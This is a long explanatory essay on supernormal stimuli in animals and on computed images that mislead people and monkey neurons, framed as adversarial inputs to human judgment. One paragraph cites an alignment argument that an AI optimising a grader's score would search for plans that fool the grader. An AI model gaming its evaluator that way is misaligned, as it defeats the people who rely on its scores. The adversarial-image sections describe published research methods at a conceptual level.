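# Supernormal stimuli and engineered products as adversarial inputs to human judgment

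## The question and the terms it needs

A supernormal stimulus is an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for. The textbook case is a gull that prefers an oversized model egg to its own. In the 1950s and 1960s, the Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends tried about two hundred fake eggs on gulls, many of them on the island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the birds would do almost anything to retrieve an egg-like object if it was big enough.

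A gambler who has been playing a slot machine for three hours may know that it pays out less than players put in and still press the button again. Like the gull, she is responding strongly to an object that nothing in her ancestors' world resembled, and she seems to lose by it. *Neuroscience of Internet Pornography Addiction* quotes the psychologist Deirdre Barrett, who draws the same comparison for sweets, salted snacks, pornography and video games. Barrett writes that animals mostly meet supernormal stimuli when experimenters build them, whereas "We humans can produce our own."

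Baerends was studying how gulls recognise eggs and did not profit from their mistakes, whereas the casino earns money while the player keeps playing. The player, unlike the gull, can also look back on the evening and decide whether she is glad of it. In machine learning, an adversarial input is one that fools a system. To call the slot machine an adversarial input to human judgment, we therefore need to know who chose the input and what would make the player's response a mistake.

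### Evaluators and what reaches them

The gull and the player each have an evaluator, which is whatever in an animal or person rates options and moves it towards the higher-rated ones. An evaluator need not be a single organ or conscious. *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition* describes how human drives for food, movement and novelty work without any awareness of what they are good for. For example, people eat ripe fruit because it tastes pleasant, and it nourishes them.

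An evaluator of this kind relies on cues, and a cue can stop being a reliable sign of what it used to indicate. *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* points out that the sweetness receptors of most mammals evolved where sugar was scarce and are not adapted to the concentrations in modern soft drinks. The same paper defines a supernormal stimulus as one that controls behaviour more effectively than natural stimuli do, and so can override normal behaviour. *An Attempt to Explain Visual Aesthetic Appreciation* requires only a stronger response than the natural stimulus produces, and includes chocolate, whose makers have tuned their recipes for maximal effect. According to *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, researchers have not settled what separates a superstimulus from an ordinary stimulus, or whether seeking one out is maladaptive. The definition that requires only a stronger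 response is better to work with because it leaves the question of harm open.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) describe adversarial examples in machine learning as "inputs with imperceptible perturbations that fool neural networks". For example, an image classifier may mislabel a photograph after someone alters it too slightly for a person to notice. Gorton and Lewis favour one explanation but report that the field has no consensus on the mechanism, which is a reason not to base the comparison with people on a shared mechanism. Imperceptibility doesn't carry over either, because a product such as a slot machine is easy to notice.

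The relation between an input, an evaluator and a search does carry over. An adversarial input is one that someone or something selected because an evaluator misjudges it. Both the misjudgment and the selection are necessary. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* (Cofnas, 2016) discusses marine bacteria that carry tiny magnets and follow the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the pull towards magnetic north leads them down into the oxygen-poor water they need. If a northern bacterium is moved to the southern hemisphere, the same pull takes it up towards the oxygen-rich surface. The bacterium misjudges its surroundings, but the input isn't adversarial because nobody picked the southern hemisphere to mislead bacteria.

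The opposite case is a product that was selected for its appeal and that people judge correctly. A baker who tries twenty recipes and keeps the one customers like best has run a search against their evaluators, and the result may be better bread. A company that keeps whichever version sells best will keep real improvements, along with anything that makes the product seem better than it is. It may never know which it has kept, and it doesn't need to intend any deception. The word "because" in the definition makes a product adversarial to the extent that people's misjudgment led to its selection.

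Outside optimization is a search, by another party or by a process such as natural selection, for inputs that a given evaluator will rate highly. The standard natural example is the cuckoo chick, whose begging call gets the host parents to feed it, to the detriment of their own young. The call evolved without any planning by cuckoos, because chicks whose calls got them more food survived more often.

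In own planning, a person generates, rates and chooses plans for her own ends. On Saturday morning, the slot player came up with three options: visiting her sister, going to the cinema or going to the casino. The casino appealed to her most. By the time she sat down at the machine, its designers had already tried and discarded many ways of building it. Her evaluator may well be the same in the morning and in the evening, but the options came from different sources and were chosen for different purposes.

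### Error by which standard

Saying that an evaluator misjudged something means comparing its rating with a standard. Discussions of this subject use two standards, reproductive fitness and the person's considered judgment, and much of the confusion in popular writing on superstimuli comes from switching between them without saying so.

Cofnas defines evolutionary mismatch as a change in the environment that stops a trait from producing, or makes it less able to produce, the effects for which selection favoured it. On this account, supernormal stimuli are cases of misrepresentation. The animal's internal state represents an object as a clear example of a mate, an egg or a safe habitat, when it may be none of these. Unlike earlier philosophers, Cofnas does not define mismatch as harmful. For example, a mouse may have mechanisms whose function is to escape from cats. In a place without cats,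 those mechanisms never perform that function, but the mouse is better off.

So a trait can fail at its evolved function without any loss of fitness or welfare. Fitness and welfare can also diverge, as in Cofnas's mild example of the suburban lawn. People seem to have an evolved liking for green, open ground with scattered trees, and a lawn is a brighter, more even green than any savannah was. Some of the herbicides used on lawns may lower fertility. If they do, the owner's attraction to the lawn is a mistake in terms of fitness. But he also enjoys the view, and if he knew about the herbicides, he might or might not think it worth the risk by his own standards.

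Contraception is the clearest case. Sexual pleasure evolved because it led to offspring, and couples who use contraception have the pleasure while preventing the offspring. Prospect's *what drives the human*, a review of the psychologist Keith Stanovich's book *The Robot's Rebellion*, describes this as people pursuing their own goal while frustrating the one their genes "meant" the pleasure to serve. If fitness were the standard, protected sex would fool the evaluator about as thoroughly as anything could. Yet most of the people involved have thought about it and are content, and nobody has deceived them about anything they care about.

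Music is often the next example, but it is a weaker one. The psychologist Steven Pinker called it "auditory cheesecake", meaning that it pleases faculties that evolved for other purposes. But Mehr, Krasnow and colleagues (2020) argue in *Origins of music in credible signaling* that music is itself an adaptation, which evolved as a credible signal between coalitions and in the care of infants. If they are right, songs may be doing what they evolved to do. The dispute makes no difference to a person deciding whether her evenings at the piano are well spent, because she could fully accept Pinker's account and still choose to keep playing.

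People can also regret behavior that was not a mistake by the standard of fitness. For example, a man may regret for the rest of his life an affair that left him with two more children.

Biology provides the only standard for judging the gull's response. When someone accuses a product of exploiting people, the standard that matters is considered judgment, meaning what a person would endorse after informed reflection. Evolution can explain why a food or a game is so attractive, but that doesn't show that giving in to the attraction was an error.

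### Wanting, liking and considered judgment

If a person's own judgment is the standard, it is hard to see how that judgment could be wrong. For her evaluator to be mistaken in rating the slot machine highly, the rating would have to conflict with values that are also hers.

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish wanting, the pull of a reward or a sign of it, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually occur together, so ordinary speech doesn't separate them, but a person can feel strongly drawn to something she barely enjoys when she gets it. A slot player in her third hour may be in that state. Someone watching her couldn't tell, because wanting keeps her playing whether or not she enjoys it.

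Considered judgment is distinct from both wanting and liking. Philosophy for Life's *Keith Stanovich and The Robot's Rebellion* explains it through the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires and second-order desires, which are desires about first-order ones. A heroin addict may prefer to take heroin and also prefer not to have that preference. People can like something without endorsing it, just as they can want something without liking it. Someone who eats too much chocolate can want it, like it very much and still wish she ate less.

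Second-order desires can be mistaken, though. A man raised to be ashamed of dancing may wish he didn't enjoy it, but with more information and some reflection he might lose the shame and keep dancing. This is why the standard is based on informed reflection and doesn't automatically favor second-order desires.

*Neural substrates of cue reactivity and craving in gambling disorder* cites brain imaging findings that cues for drugs, food, sex and gambling all produce responses in the striatum, the anterior cingulate and the insula. That fits the idea that a gambling machine engages some of the same brain systems as a meal. But activity in these regions when someone sees a picture of a slot machine does not by itself distinguish wanting from liking, and it does not indicate whether the person would endorse either.

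### The objection that people like what they buy

An economist might object that people who buy a product like it, and that their purchases are the best evidence of this. A slot player pays for an evening's entertainment, as a cinemagoer does, and nobody says that the film exploited a flaw in the cinemagoer's judgment. On this view, observers call products "adversarial" when they don't share the pleasure that buyers get from them.

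The objection is right in many cases, including the baker's, but wrong if it treats choice as conclusive evidence of what people prefer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) formalises the difficulty. The paper models a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function that assigns a value to outcomes and *p* is a planner that turns *R* into behaviour, competently or not. An observer sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*), which many different pairs can produce. For example, a planner that always maximises *R* acts exactly like one that always minimises −*R*.

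An appendix extends the model to manipulation. It adds to each situation a bit that records whether someone has interfered with the person. When the bit is 0, she follows her ordinary policy, and when it is 1, she follows the policy that maximises some other reward function, *R*ᵃ. Her behaviour under interference is equally consistent with two descriptions, that she now values *R*ᵃ and that she values what she always did but something has overridden it. A slot machine is mild compared with the paper's examples, which range from propaganda to coerced brain surgery. The argument does not show that slot machines override anyone's values, but it does mean that counting how many people play, and for how long, cannot settle whether they do.

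*Machine Love* (2023) describes a small simulation in which an artificial agent's choices diverge from what benefits it. The agent has needs loosely modelled on Maslow's hierarchy and moves among cells that replenish them. Some cells for the need to belong have extra appeal but replenish the need less. The agent prefers these cells and spends longer at them, and across 40 runs its flourishing fell as the experimenters lowered the rate of replenishment. Because the experimenters built in the gap between appeal and benefit, the result is not evidence that any real product has one, but it does show that such a product would look popular from outside.

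Telling the two readings apart requires evidence other than the purchase itself. Regret is one kind, though a gambler who lost may regret only the losing. It would mean more if players regretted evenings that went about as they expected. People who spend money or effort to have less of a thing give better evidence, because complaining takes little of either. If the slot player signs a form that bars her from the casino, or buys software that blocks gambling sites, she is acting to restrict her own later choices, which makes it hard to maintain that those choices express all she wants. An objector can still ask why her decision to sign the form should represent what she wants when her decision to play does not. The answer has to be that she is calmer and better informed when she signs, which needs to be checked.

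Another kind of evidence is whether her choice changes with information. If she stops playing once she learns how the odds work, her earlier play rested on a false belief, and the objection fails in her case. If she keeps playing, she may enjoy the game enough to accept what it really costs, or it may attract her regardless of what she knows. Only the other kinds of evidence could distinguish between these explanations.

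Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues against building AI systems that aim for high scores from a grader, because such a system would search for plans that fool the grader. He holds that people do not plan by exploiting their own judgment in this way. Engineered products look like counterexamples, since people do seem to pursue things that their judgment overrates. Whether they are counterexamples depends on who searches for the weakness in that judgment. Turner's claim survives if a product's designers found the weakness and the user only encountered the result, but a user who went looking for it herself would be evidence against the claim.

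## Why animals prefer exaggerated versions of natural signals

Biologists can directly study the origins of exploitable weaknesses in animal judgment, because they can change one feature of a model stimulus at a time and count the animals' responses.

### The red patch and the red rod

An animal's innate reactions tend to depend on a few features of an object and ignore the rest. Niko Tinbergen (1948) called these features sign stimuli in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. A robin defending its territory, for example, will attack a tuft of red feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. Gulls will try to incubate almost anything rounded, across a wide range of sizes and colours. Relying on a few features seldom leads to mistakes in nature, where most of the round things in a gull's nest are eggs.

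A herring gull chick begs by pecking at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent then brings up food. Tinbergen describes a 1937 test in which Friedrich Goethe showed newly hatched chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its red patch painted yellow. Two chicks from the nest pecked 66 times at the head with the red patch and 26 times at the painted one. Tinbergen later tested cardboard heads with patches of several colours, and his experiment became famous as proof that chicks prefer red.

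In Tinbergen's original data, however, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. Tinbergen blamed his method, because he had shown the red-patched model more often than any other. He adjusted the figures, and in later publications he described an experiment he never carried out, in which every model appeared equally often. He left his data sheets at Leiden when he moved to Oxford, and they eventually reached Carel ten Cate, a Leiden biologist. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate noticed discrepancies between the sheets and the published accounts, and that students on his course suggested repeating the experiment.

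Ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it again failed to come first. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the others kept their order. They also confirmed that the extra showings had made the chicks lose more interest in the red model than in the others. Tinbergen had correctly guessed the flaw in his experiment, but he had reported what he inferred as if he had observed it.

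This replication is about the colour of a natural signal, so it leaves open whether an unnatural object can draw more pecks. In a study Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published in 1950, the object that drew the most pecks was a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looks very little like a gull. They ran no statistical test on the difference. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-Backed Gull Chicks Larus Fuscus*, tested the rod on a closely related species on Flat Holm, an island in the Bristol Channel. In one series, chicks pecked at the rod an average of 20.9 times in 30 seconds, compared with 10.4 times at a cardboard model of an adult's head.

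In the same series, Ross-Smith gave the model head one feature of the rod at a time. White stripes raised the rate to 17.1 pecks and an all-red bill raised it to 13.9, while lengthening or thinning the bill barely changed it. The four separate gains add up to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's whole advantage of 10.5, so no single feature of the rod has to be extraordinary. Cofnas describes the general principle that if the effects of several sign stimuli add together, an object that combines them can outdo almost any natural object.

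The rod's advantage did not hold in a second series, in which Ross-Smith started with models that had most of the rod's features and removed one at a time. The ordinary head drew 20.1 pecks and the rod 22.0, which is not a significant difference, so "twice as attractive as a parent" describes only one set of comparisons. Ross-Smith suggests that seeing so many attractive models had raised the chicks' general level of pecking. In another species, Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* reports that a normally shaped bill drew significantly more pecks than a rounded or very short one, but not significantly more than a long, thin one.

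It is also unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest first sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested this with 31 incubator-hatched chicks, which pecked at a model of the underside of the head about as often as at the ordinary profile. Chicks of several gull species whose parents have no red patch also prefer rods. Ross-Smith instead favours the explanation that the rod resembles food. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and striped, and earlier researchers had noticed that chicks make peeping calls at model heads but are mostly silent when they peck at rods. If this explanation is right, the rod may exaggerate features of food rather than of the parent. Ross-Smith's experiments could not rule out that the preference is a by-product of how the chick's nervous system works.

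A natural signal is not always the most effective one, even compared with an ordinary alternative. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna Macrura* reports that tern chicks pecked more at a black-tipped beak, which adults have in winter, than at the plain red beak their parents have in the breeding season.

### Eggs and wings

Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent, who published their main results on egg features in 1982, put two model eggs side by side on the rim of a herring gull's nest and recorded which one the returning bird rolled in first. Gulls often favour one side of the nest, so the researchers enlarged the egg on the less favoured side until the bird chose it. The extra size needed gave them a measure of the bird's preference for a position, and they could express the value of a colour or a pattern of speckles in the same unit. The gulls preferred eggs larger than their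 own, green eggs to ones of the natural brownish colour, and eggs with more speckles. As with the rod, the effects of the separate features were roughly additive.

In the 1950s, the German zoologist Dietrich Magnus studied the silver-washed fritillary, a butterfly whose males chase the flashing orange wings of females. He built a drum with orange and dark stripes that flickered faster the faster it turned. Males grew more attracted as the flicker sped up, well past the rate of a female's wingbeats, until it approached the fastest rate their eyes could follow. Males also chose plain orange paper models over receptive females with natural markings.

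Chicks pecked most at rods of intermediate thickness. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness, they pecked 13.3 times at a 1 mm rod, about 18.6 times at 3 and 4.5 mm rods, and 15.7 times at a 12 mm rod. The butterflies' preference for fast flicker had no such peak within the range they could see, so one explanation may not cover both preferences.

### Peak shift

Ordinary learning can lead an animal to prefer a stimulus a little beyond the familiar one. An animal that has learned to choose the larger of two squares will often reject that square when it appears beside a still larger one. In 1937, the American psychologist Kenneth Spence showed that the animal could do this without having learned "choose the larger" or any other rule about comparison.

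He assumed that rewarding responses to one stimulus builds up a tendency to respond, which spreads to similar stimuli and weakens as similarity decreases. Not rewarding responses to another stimulus builds up a tendency to hold back, which spreads in the same way. The response to any stimulus is the first tendency minus the second. This subtraction reduces responses most on the unrewarded side, so the peak response shifts away from the unrewarded stimulus.

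Suppose that the rewarded stimulus is at 0 on some scale and the unrewarded one is at −1. Let the attraction be exp(−x²/2) and the inhibition be half as strong, so that the net response is

R(x) = exp(−x²/2) − 0.5·exp(−(x+1)²/2).

| Stimulus, x | Attraction | Inhibition | Net response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 (unrewarded) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 0 (rewarded) | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
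| 1 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Moving from 0 to 0.29 reduces attraction by 0.04 but reduces inhibition by 0.08. In what is called peak shift, the net response therefore peaks at a stimulus the animal has never encountered, and is about 6% stronger there than at the rewarded stimulus.

Harley Hanson demonstrated peak shift in pigeons in 1959. He rewarded them for pecking at a key lit with yellowish-green light of 550 nanometres. Some groups also saw a slightly longer wavelength that never brought a reward. He then stopped all rewards and tested the birds on a range of colours. Birds trained only on 550 pecked most at 550, whereas birds that had also learned to ignore a longer wavelength pecked most at around 540, further from the one they ignored. The shift was larger when the unrewarded colour had been closer to 550. The formula gives the same pattern, with the peak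 falling back to about 0.11 if the unrewarded stimulus moves out to −2.

Spence's theory predicts the position of the peak better than its height. The trained birds pecked considerably more at their favourite colour than the other birds did at theirs. Under the theory they should have pecked less, because subtraction can only lower a response.

These curves also cannot produce a preference that keeps growing with size, because the net response never exceeds the attraction, which fades with distance from the rewarded stimulus. At x = 3 the net response is about 0.01, so an animal that followed this formula would prefer a slight exaggeration and almost ignore a gross one. The chicks responded to the rod's thickness in roughly this way, but the butterflies did not respond to flicker like this. *Endless forms of sexual selection* distinguishes peak shift from open-ended gradients, in which responsiveness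 keeps rising as the trait becomes more extreme.

Another difficulty is that Ross-Smith's incubator chicks had never pecked at a bill that failed to feed them. If anything served as the unrewarded stimulus, it did so during the evolution of their species.

### How a preference can keep growing

In *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, the psychologist John Staddon (1975) gave an evolutionary explanation for this preference. Gulls sometimes come across objects smaller than a good egg, such as pebbles and stunted eggs, and a bird that preferred them would leave fewer offspring. A preference for giant eggs did no harm, because no gull could lay one. Selection therefore acted only against preferring small eggs, and a simple preference for the larger egg worked well enough.

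*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* offers a similar explanation, based on experiments with small cichlid fish that live in empty snail shells. The researchers printed replica shells with features as far as three standard deviations above the population average. The most common pattern of preference was open-ended, meaning that the fish favoured the most exaggerated shells on offer. Such a preference can evolve if the benefit of choosing slightly exaggerated shells outweighs the harm of occasionally choosing one that is too extreme. Even the most exaggerated replicas were still plausible shells, so the experiment did not test supernormal stimuli proper. But no snail gains anything when a fish moves into an empty shell, so a preference for exaggeration can evidently evolve without anyone trying to please or deceive the chooser.

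The biologists Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist sought to explain the preference through generalisation, the way animals respond to stimuli that resemble familiar ones. In a 2003 review of about a century of experiments, they argued that peak shift and supernormal responses are essentially the same phenomenon. In their account, the response depends on how a change in the stimulus affects the animal's senses. Changing a light's wavelength shifts stimulation from some receptors to others, and responses then tend to form a peak. A louder sound mostly stimulates the same receptors more strongly, and responses often keep rising past the loudness used in training.

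Suppose an animal is trained to respond to a tone of strength 2 and ignore a tone of strength 1. It can do this by responding with the tone's strength minus 1, which gives 1 for the first tone and 0 for the second. The same rule gives a stronger response, 3, to a tone of strength 4. Training never corrected this response because it never included a tone that strong.

The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because Staddon explains why selection would not remove an extreme preference, while Ghirlanda and Enquist explain why the preference would exist in the first place. Hanson's pigeons support the generalisation account of how the preference arises. Their ancestors had never found food behind lit plastic keys, yet a few training sessions gave the pigeons a preference for a colour that had never been rewarded. Staddon's account is needed to explain why some preferences have stayed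 open-ended, since selection should eventually limit any preference that regularly causes animals to lose offspring. On either account, the mistakes occur with stimuli outside the range on which training or selection has corrected the evaluator.

Gulls haven't evolved striped red rods for bills, even though chicks respond to natural variation in the signal. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that they pecked more at a larger spot. Adults respond to it too. In *Families on the spot* (2009), researchers enlarged the red spot of one bird in pairs of yellow-legged gulls, and its partner doubled its effort in feeding the young. But a parent has to catch food with its bill, and Ross-Smith points out that too stimulating a bill could be a disadvantage. Chicks would waste energy on pecking, and they have to switch their attention from the bill to the food when it arrives.

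### Experimenters, accidents and exploiters

Experimenters made the rod, the model eggs and the striped drum, but biologists have found similar preferences by altering living animals. Ross-Smith cites Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment, in which female widowbirds responded more strongly to males whose long tails he had lengthened. Ross-Smith also cites an experiment in which female least auklets preferred males wearing the crest of a related species. Baerends's two hundred eggs were a kind of search, but he was interested in unattractive eggs as well as attractive ones and had no reason to keep improving the one that fooled gulls best.

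Some stimuli fool animals by accident. In 1983, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported that male jewel beetles in Western Australia were trying to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles were short, brown and shiny, with small bumps near the base that reflected light much as the female's wing cases do. When the entomologists laid four bottles on the ground, two attracted males within half an hour. Some males stayed on the glass while ants attacked them. The males found the bottles while searching for mates, but nobody had designed the bottles to attract beetles, and doing so did not increase the brewery's sales.

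Ecologists call such a case an evolutionary trap. A change in the environment, usually made by people, causes a once reliable cue to lead animals into harmful behaviour. Mayflies find water by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. Dry asphalt reflects such light too, sometimes more strongly polarised than light from a stream, and mayflies lay their eggs on roads, where the eggs die. Asphalt meets Staddon's condition because mayflies evolved before there were roads to select against a preference for the strongest signal. It is not an adversarial input, since road builders didn't choose it for its effect on mayflies.

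The begging call of a cuckoo chick is different, because natural selection shaped it by its effect on the host. In the late 1990s, Nick Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble studied how one cuckoo chick gets reed warblers to bring it as much food as they bring a whole brood of their own. When they put a single young blackbird or thrush of similar size into a reed warbler's nest, the parents fed it less than they would feed a cuckoo, so size alone did not explain the feeding. When they also played a cuckoo's begging calls from a loudspeaker beside the nest, the parents brought food as fast as they would for a cuckoo. The call is so rapid that it sounds like several hungry chicks.

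A reed warbler that brings more food when it hears faster calling is following a good rule, because faster calling normally means more chicks or hungrier ones. A cuckoo chick calls faster than a single warbler chick would, but not faster than a brood. Not every conspicuous feature of a cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus. Noble and colleagues found in 1999 that the red inside of its mouth did not act as one for three common hosts.

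Cuckoo begging calls do not make every bird species feed more. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a playback experiment with barn swallows, which cuckoos rarely use as hosts. Males fed less often when they heard cuckoo calls, and females fed less often when the calls came from cuckoos that common hosts had raised. The researchers had expected the calls to increase feeding. The call may have evolved to suit the cuckoo's usual hosts and so fail on others, or unfamiliar calls may make swallows cautious. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

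Sexually deceptive orchids offer no nectar. Their flowers imitate the scent of a female bee or wasp, and males that try to mate with them carry pollen from one flower to the next. Nicolas Vereecken and Florian Schiestl reported in 2008 that the scent of one such orchid differed somewhat from that of the local female bees, and that males responded more strongly to the orchid. Selection on the orchid favours whatever scent brings males to the flower, and an exact copy of the females' scent would have attracted them less.

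The cuckoo and the orchid are the cases that involve sustained outside optimization, because selection in each generation starts from the calls or scents that worked best in the last. The cuckoo's begging call and the orchid's scent are adversarial inputs by the standard of fitness, since the host or the bee loses by responding and its misjudgment spreads the signal.

### How receivers resist

In papers from 1978 and 1984, the biologists John Krebs and Richard Dawkins compared animal signals to advertising, arguing that many are better understood as attempts to manipulate another animal than as ways of passing on information. When responding to a signal harms the receiver, selection favours receivers that respond less readily, which Krebs and Dawkins called sales resistance. Selection then favours signallers that overcome this resistance, and signals become louder, brighter and more repetitive.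 When both sides benefit from the response, there is no resistance to overcome, and signals can become quiet and take little energy to produce.

Many cuckoo hosts have evolved to throw out eggs that look different from their own, and cuckoo eggs have in turn come to resemble the hosts' eggs. Unlike the giant eggs in Staddon's argument, foreign eggs kept turning up in these nests, and accepting them did the hosts great harm. A few hosts also reject cuckoo chicks. Naomi Langmore and colleagues reported in 2003 that superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandoned about 40% of the nests that held a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. Exaggeration is also risky for the parasite. In a 2001 mathematical model by Holen and colleagues, hosts evolve to reject a parasite if its begging exceeds a certain intensity.

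An animal can also develop resistance within its lifetime. Male bees learn the scent of an individual orchid flower that has fooled them and avoid it afterwards, but flowers of the same species differ in scent, so the next one may fool them again.

Brown glass bottles attract jewel beetles by accident and would not change if the beetles evolved to ignore them. But when a host learns to recognise one kind of cuckoo egg, cuckoos that lay a different kind gain an advantage. Dawkins and Krebs pointed out in 1979 that selection is weaker on the host than on the cuckoo. All of a cuckoo's ancestors fooled a host, whereas many of a reed warbler's ancestors may never have met a cuckoo. Where there are no cuckoos, hosts are under no selection to resist them. Davies and Michael Brooke found in the 1980s that meadow pipits and white wagtails in Iceland, where cuckoos do not breed, accepted strange eggs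 more readily than birds of the same species in Britain.

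## Images and choice tasks computed to mislead people

Cuckoos evolved a begging call that works on reed warblers over many generations, but researchers with a good enough model of human vision can search for an image that misleads people in a few minutes. Experiments with altered photographs test whether changes too slight to alter the right answer can fool people as they fool image classifiers. Experiments with simple games test whether a similar method can steer people's choices.

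### How to compute a misleading image

An image classifier takes the colour values of an image's pixels and gives a probability for each of its categories, such as "bear" or "truck". The gradient measures how much a slight change to each value would raise or lower the probability of "truck". An attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that raises it, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A limit, written ε, keeps each value within a few levels of the original on a scale from 0 to 255.

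The nudges have a large effect because there are so many. A colour image 256 pixels square has 196,608 values. Suppose that moving any one of them by one level shifts the classifier's score by the same small amount, up or down. If every value moves one level at random, the shifts mostly cancel out, and their total is typically about 443 times that amount (the square root of 196,608). Moves that all follow the gradient shift the score in the same direction, so their total is 196,608 times that amount. Real classifiers are more complicated, but this is roughly how a network can classify an image correctly despite random noise and still fail on a computed change of the same size.

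Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system, so experimenters use a neural network to compute a change to an image, then test whether the change also misleads people, as it often misleads other networks.

### Altered photographs

In the first experiment of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), 38 people briefly saw altered photographs and chose between the true category and the one the alteration aimed at, such as dog or cat. They made more errors on these images than on controls, which carried the same alteration upside down. But the alterations were large enough (ε = 32) to hide details that people need. With unlimited time, people still got 13.5% of the altered dog and cat images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls, so hidden details may explain part of the effect.

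Three further experiments, with nearly 400 people each, used ε from 2 to 16 and had no time limit. In one of them, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". They had to pick the more cat-like version in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like version in others. Their answers shifted with the question, so they weren't just choosing whichever image looked more distorted.

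The bias grew with ε. At ε = 2, participants made the choice the networks predicted on 52% of trials, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A network not used to make the images made the predicted choice on 85.3% of trials. Google DeepMind (2024) reports that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

The result is good evidence that people are sensitive to these alterations, but weak evidence that the alterations cause mistakes. Neither omelette looks like a cat, so neither choice is wrong. When participants had to classify a single altered image, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16.

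The answers that experimenters offer can greatly affect the results, as an earlier dispute shows. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often predict how a network would label an image made to fool it, even when the image looked like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by a short list of possible answers. When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and answers, people's agreement with the networks fell to near chance.

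Veerabadran and colleagues avoided some of these problems by altering the same photograph in two ways. But their participants tended to prefer alterations that contained more edges, so part of the bias may come from faint outlines, a fairly ordinary visual cue.

### When the picture itself changes

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) obtained far larger effects in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They computed alterations on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the correct label when an image is altered to fool it. People saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. At an alteration size of 30, about 90% of their answers no longer matched the original photograph. When the experimenters targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with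 about 11% for guessing. Alterations of the same size computed on ordinary networks had almost no effect.

The two studies measure the size of an image change differently, which hides part of the reason for the gap. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to the image. A total of 30, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each image, comes to about 20 levels per value, ten times the ε = 2 at which Veerabadran and colleagues found their 52%. That total is still much less than the typical distance between two unrelated photographs, which is about 130 on the same measure. Random noise with a total of 30 doesn't stop people from recognising objects.

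It is harder to say whether the participants were wrong. When a network labels a bear as a truck, we know the label is wrong because people can see the bear. Human judgment can't serve as the standard in the same way when people themselves report a bird in an altered photograph of a dog. They are mistaken about what was photographed, but they may be right about what the picture now shows, as they would be if someone had painted a bird over the dog.

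Tests of networks have the same problem, because they usually assume that a change of up to 8 levels out of 255 never alters what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports attacks within that limit that changed a network's label and often changed how the image looked to people in a similar way. If the image looks different to people too, the network's new label may not be an error.

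### Images that drive single neurons

Experimenters can search for images that strongly excite an animal's neurons without a model of those neurons if they can record from them directly. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a late stage of visual processing where some cells respond strongly to faces or bodies. They started with 40 grey textures and recorded how strongly a neuron fired at each. They kept the ten best, made 30 new images by mutating and recombining the codes from which the network generated the images, and tested again, for up to 250 generations in one to three hours. Natural selection shapes cuckoo calls in much the same way, by favouring calls that get the host to bring more food.

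Firing in response to the synthetic images changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and on average it rose for every monkey. The best synthetic image drew significantly more firing than the best natural picture tested in 24 experiments, and a natural picture drew more in only one. Of 2,550 natural pictures, one cell responded most to those of monkey faces and torsos. Searches using that cell repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. Another site responded slightly more to photographs of a monkey caretaker in a mask and gown than to any image the search had found.

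These images fit the definition of a supernormal stimulus, at least for a single cell. They are adversarial only if the cell has misjudged something, which is doubtful. According to *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), most cells in the visual cortex respond strongly to images with little in common, such as a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A cell that responds strongly to a synthetic image is therefore not necessarily signalling "monkey".

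Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, compared monkey neurons directly with neural networks to see how much a small computed change to an image could alter a neuron's firing. Over six days they showed a monkey altered images, refitted their model to its neurons' responses and used the improved model to compute new alterations. The smallest alterations had 2.7 times as much effect on the last day as on the second, so fitting the model to the neurons accounted for much of the attack's strength.

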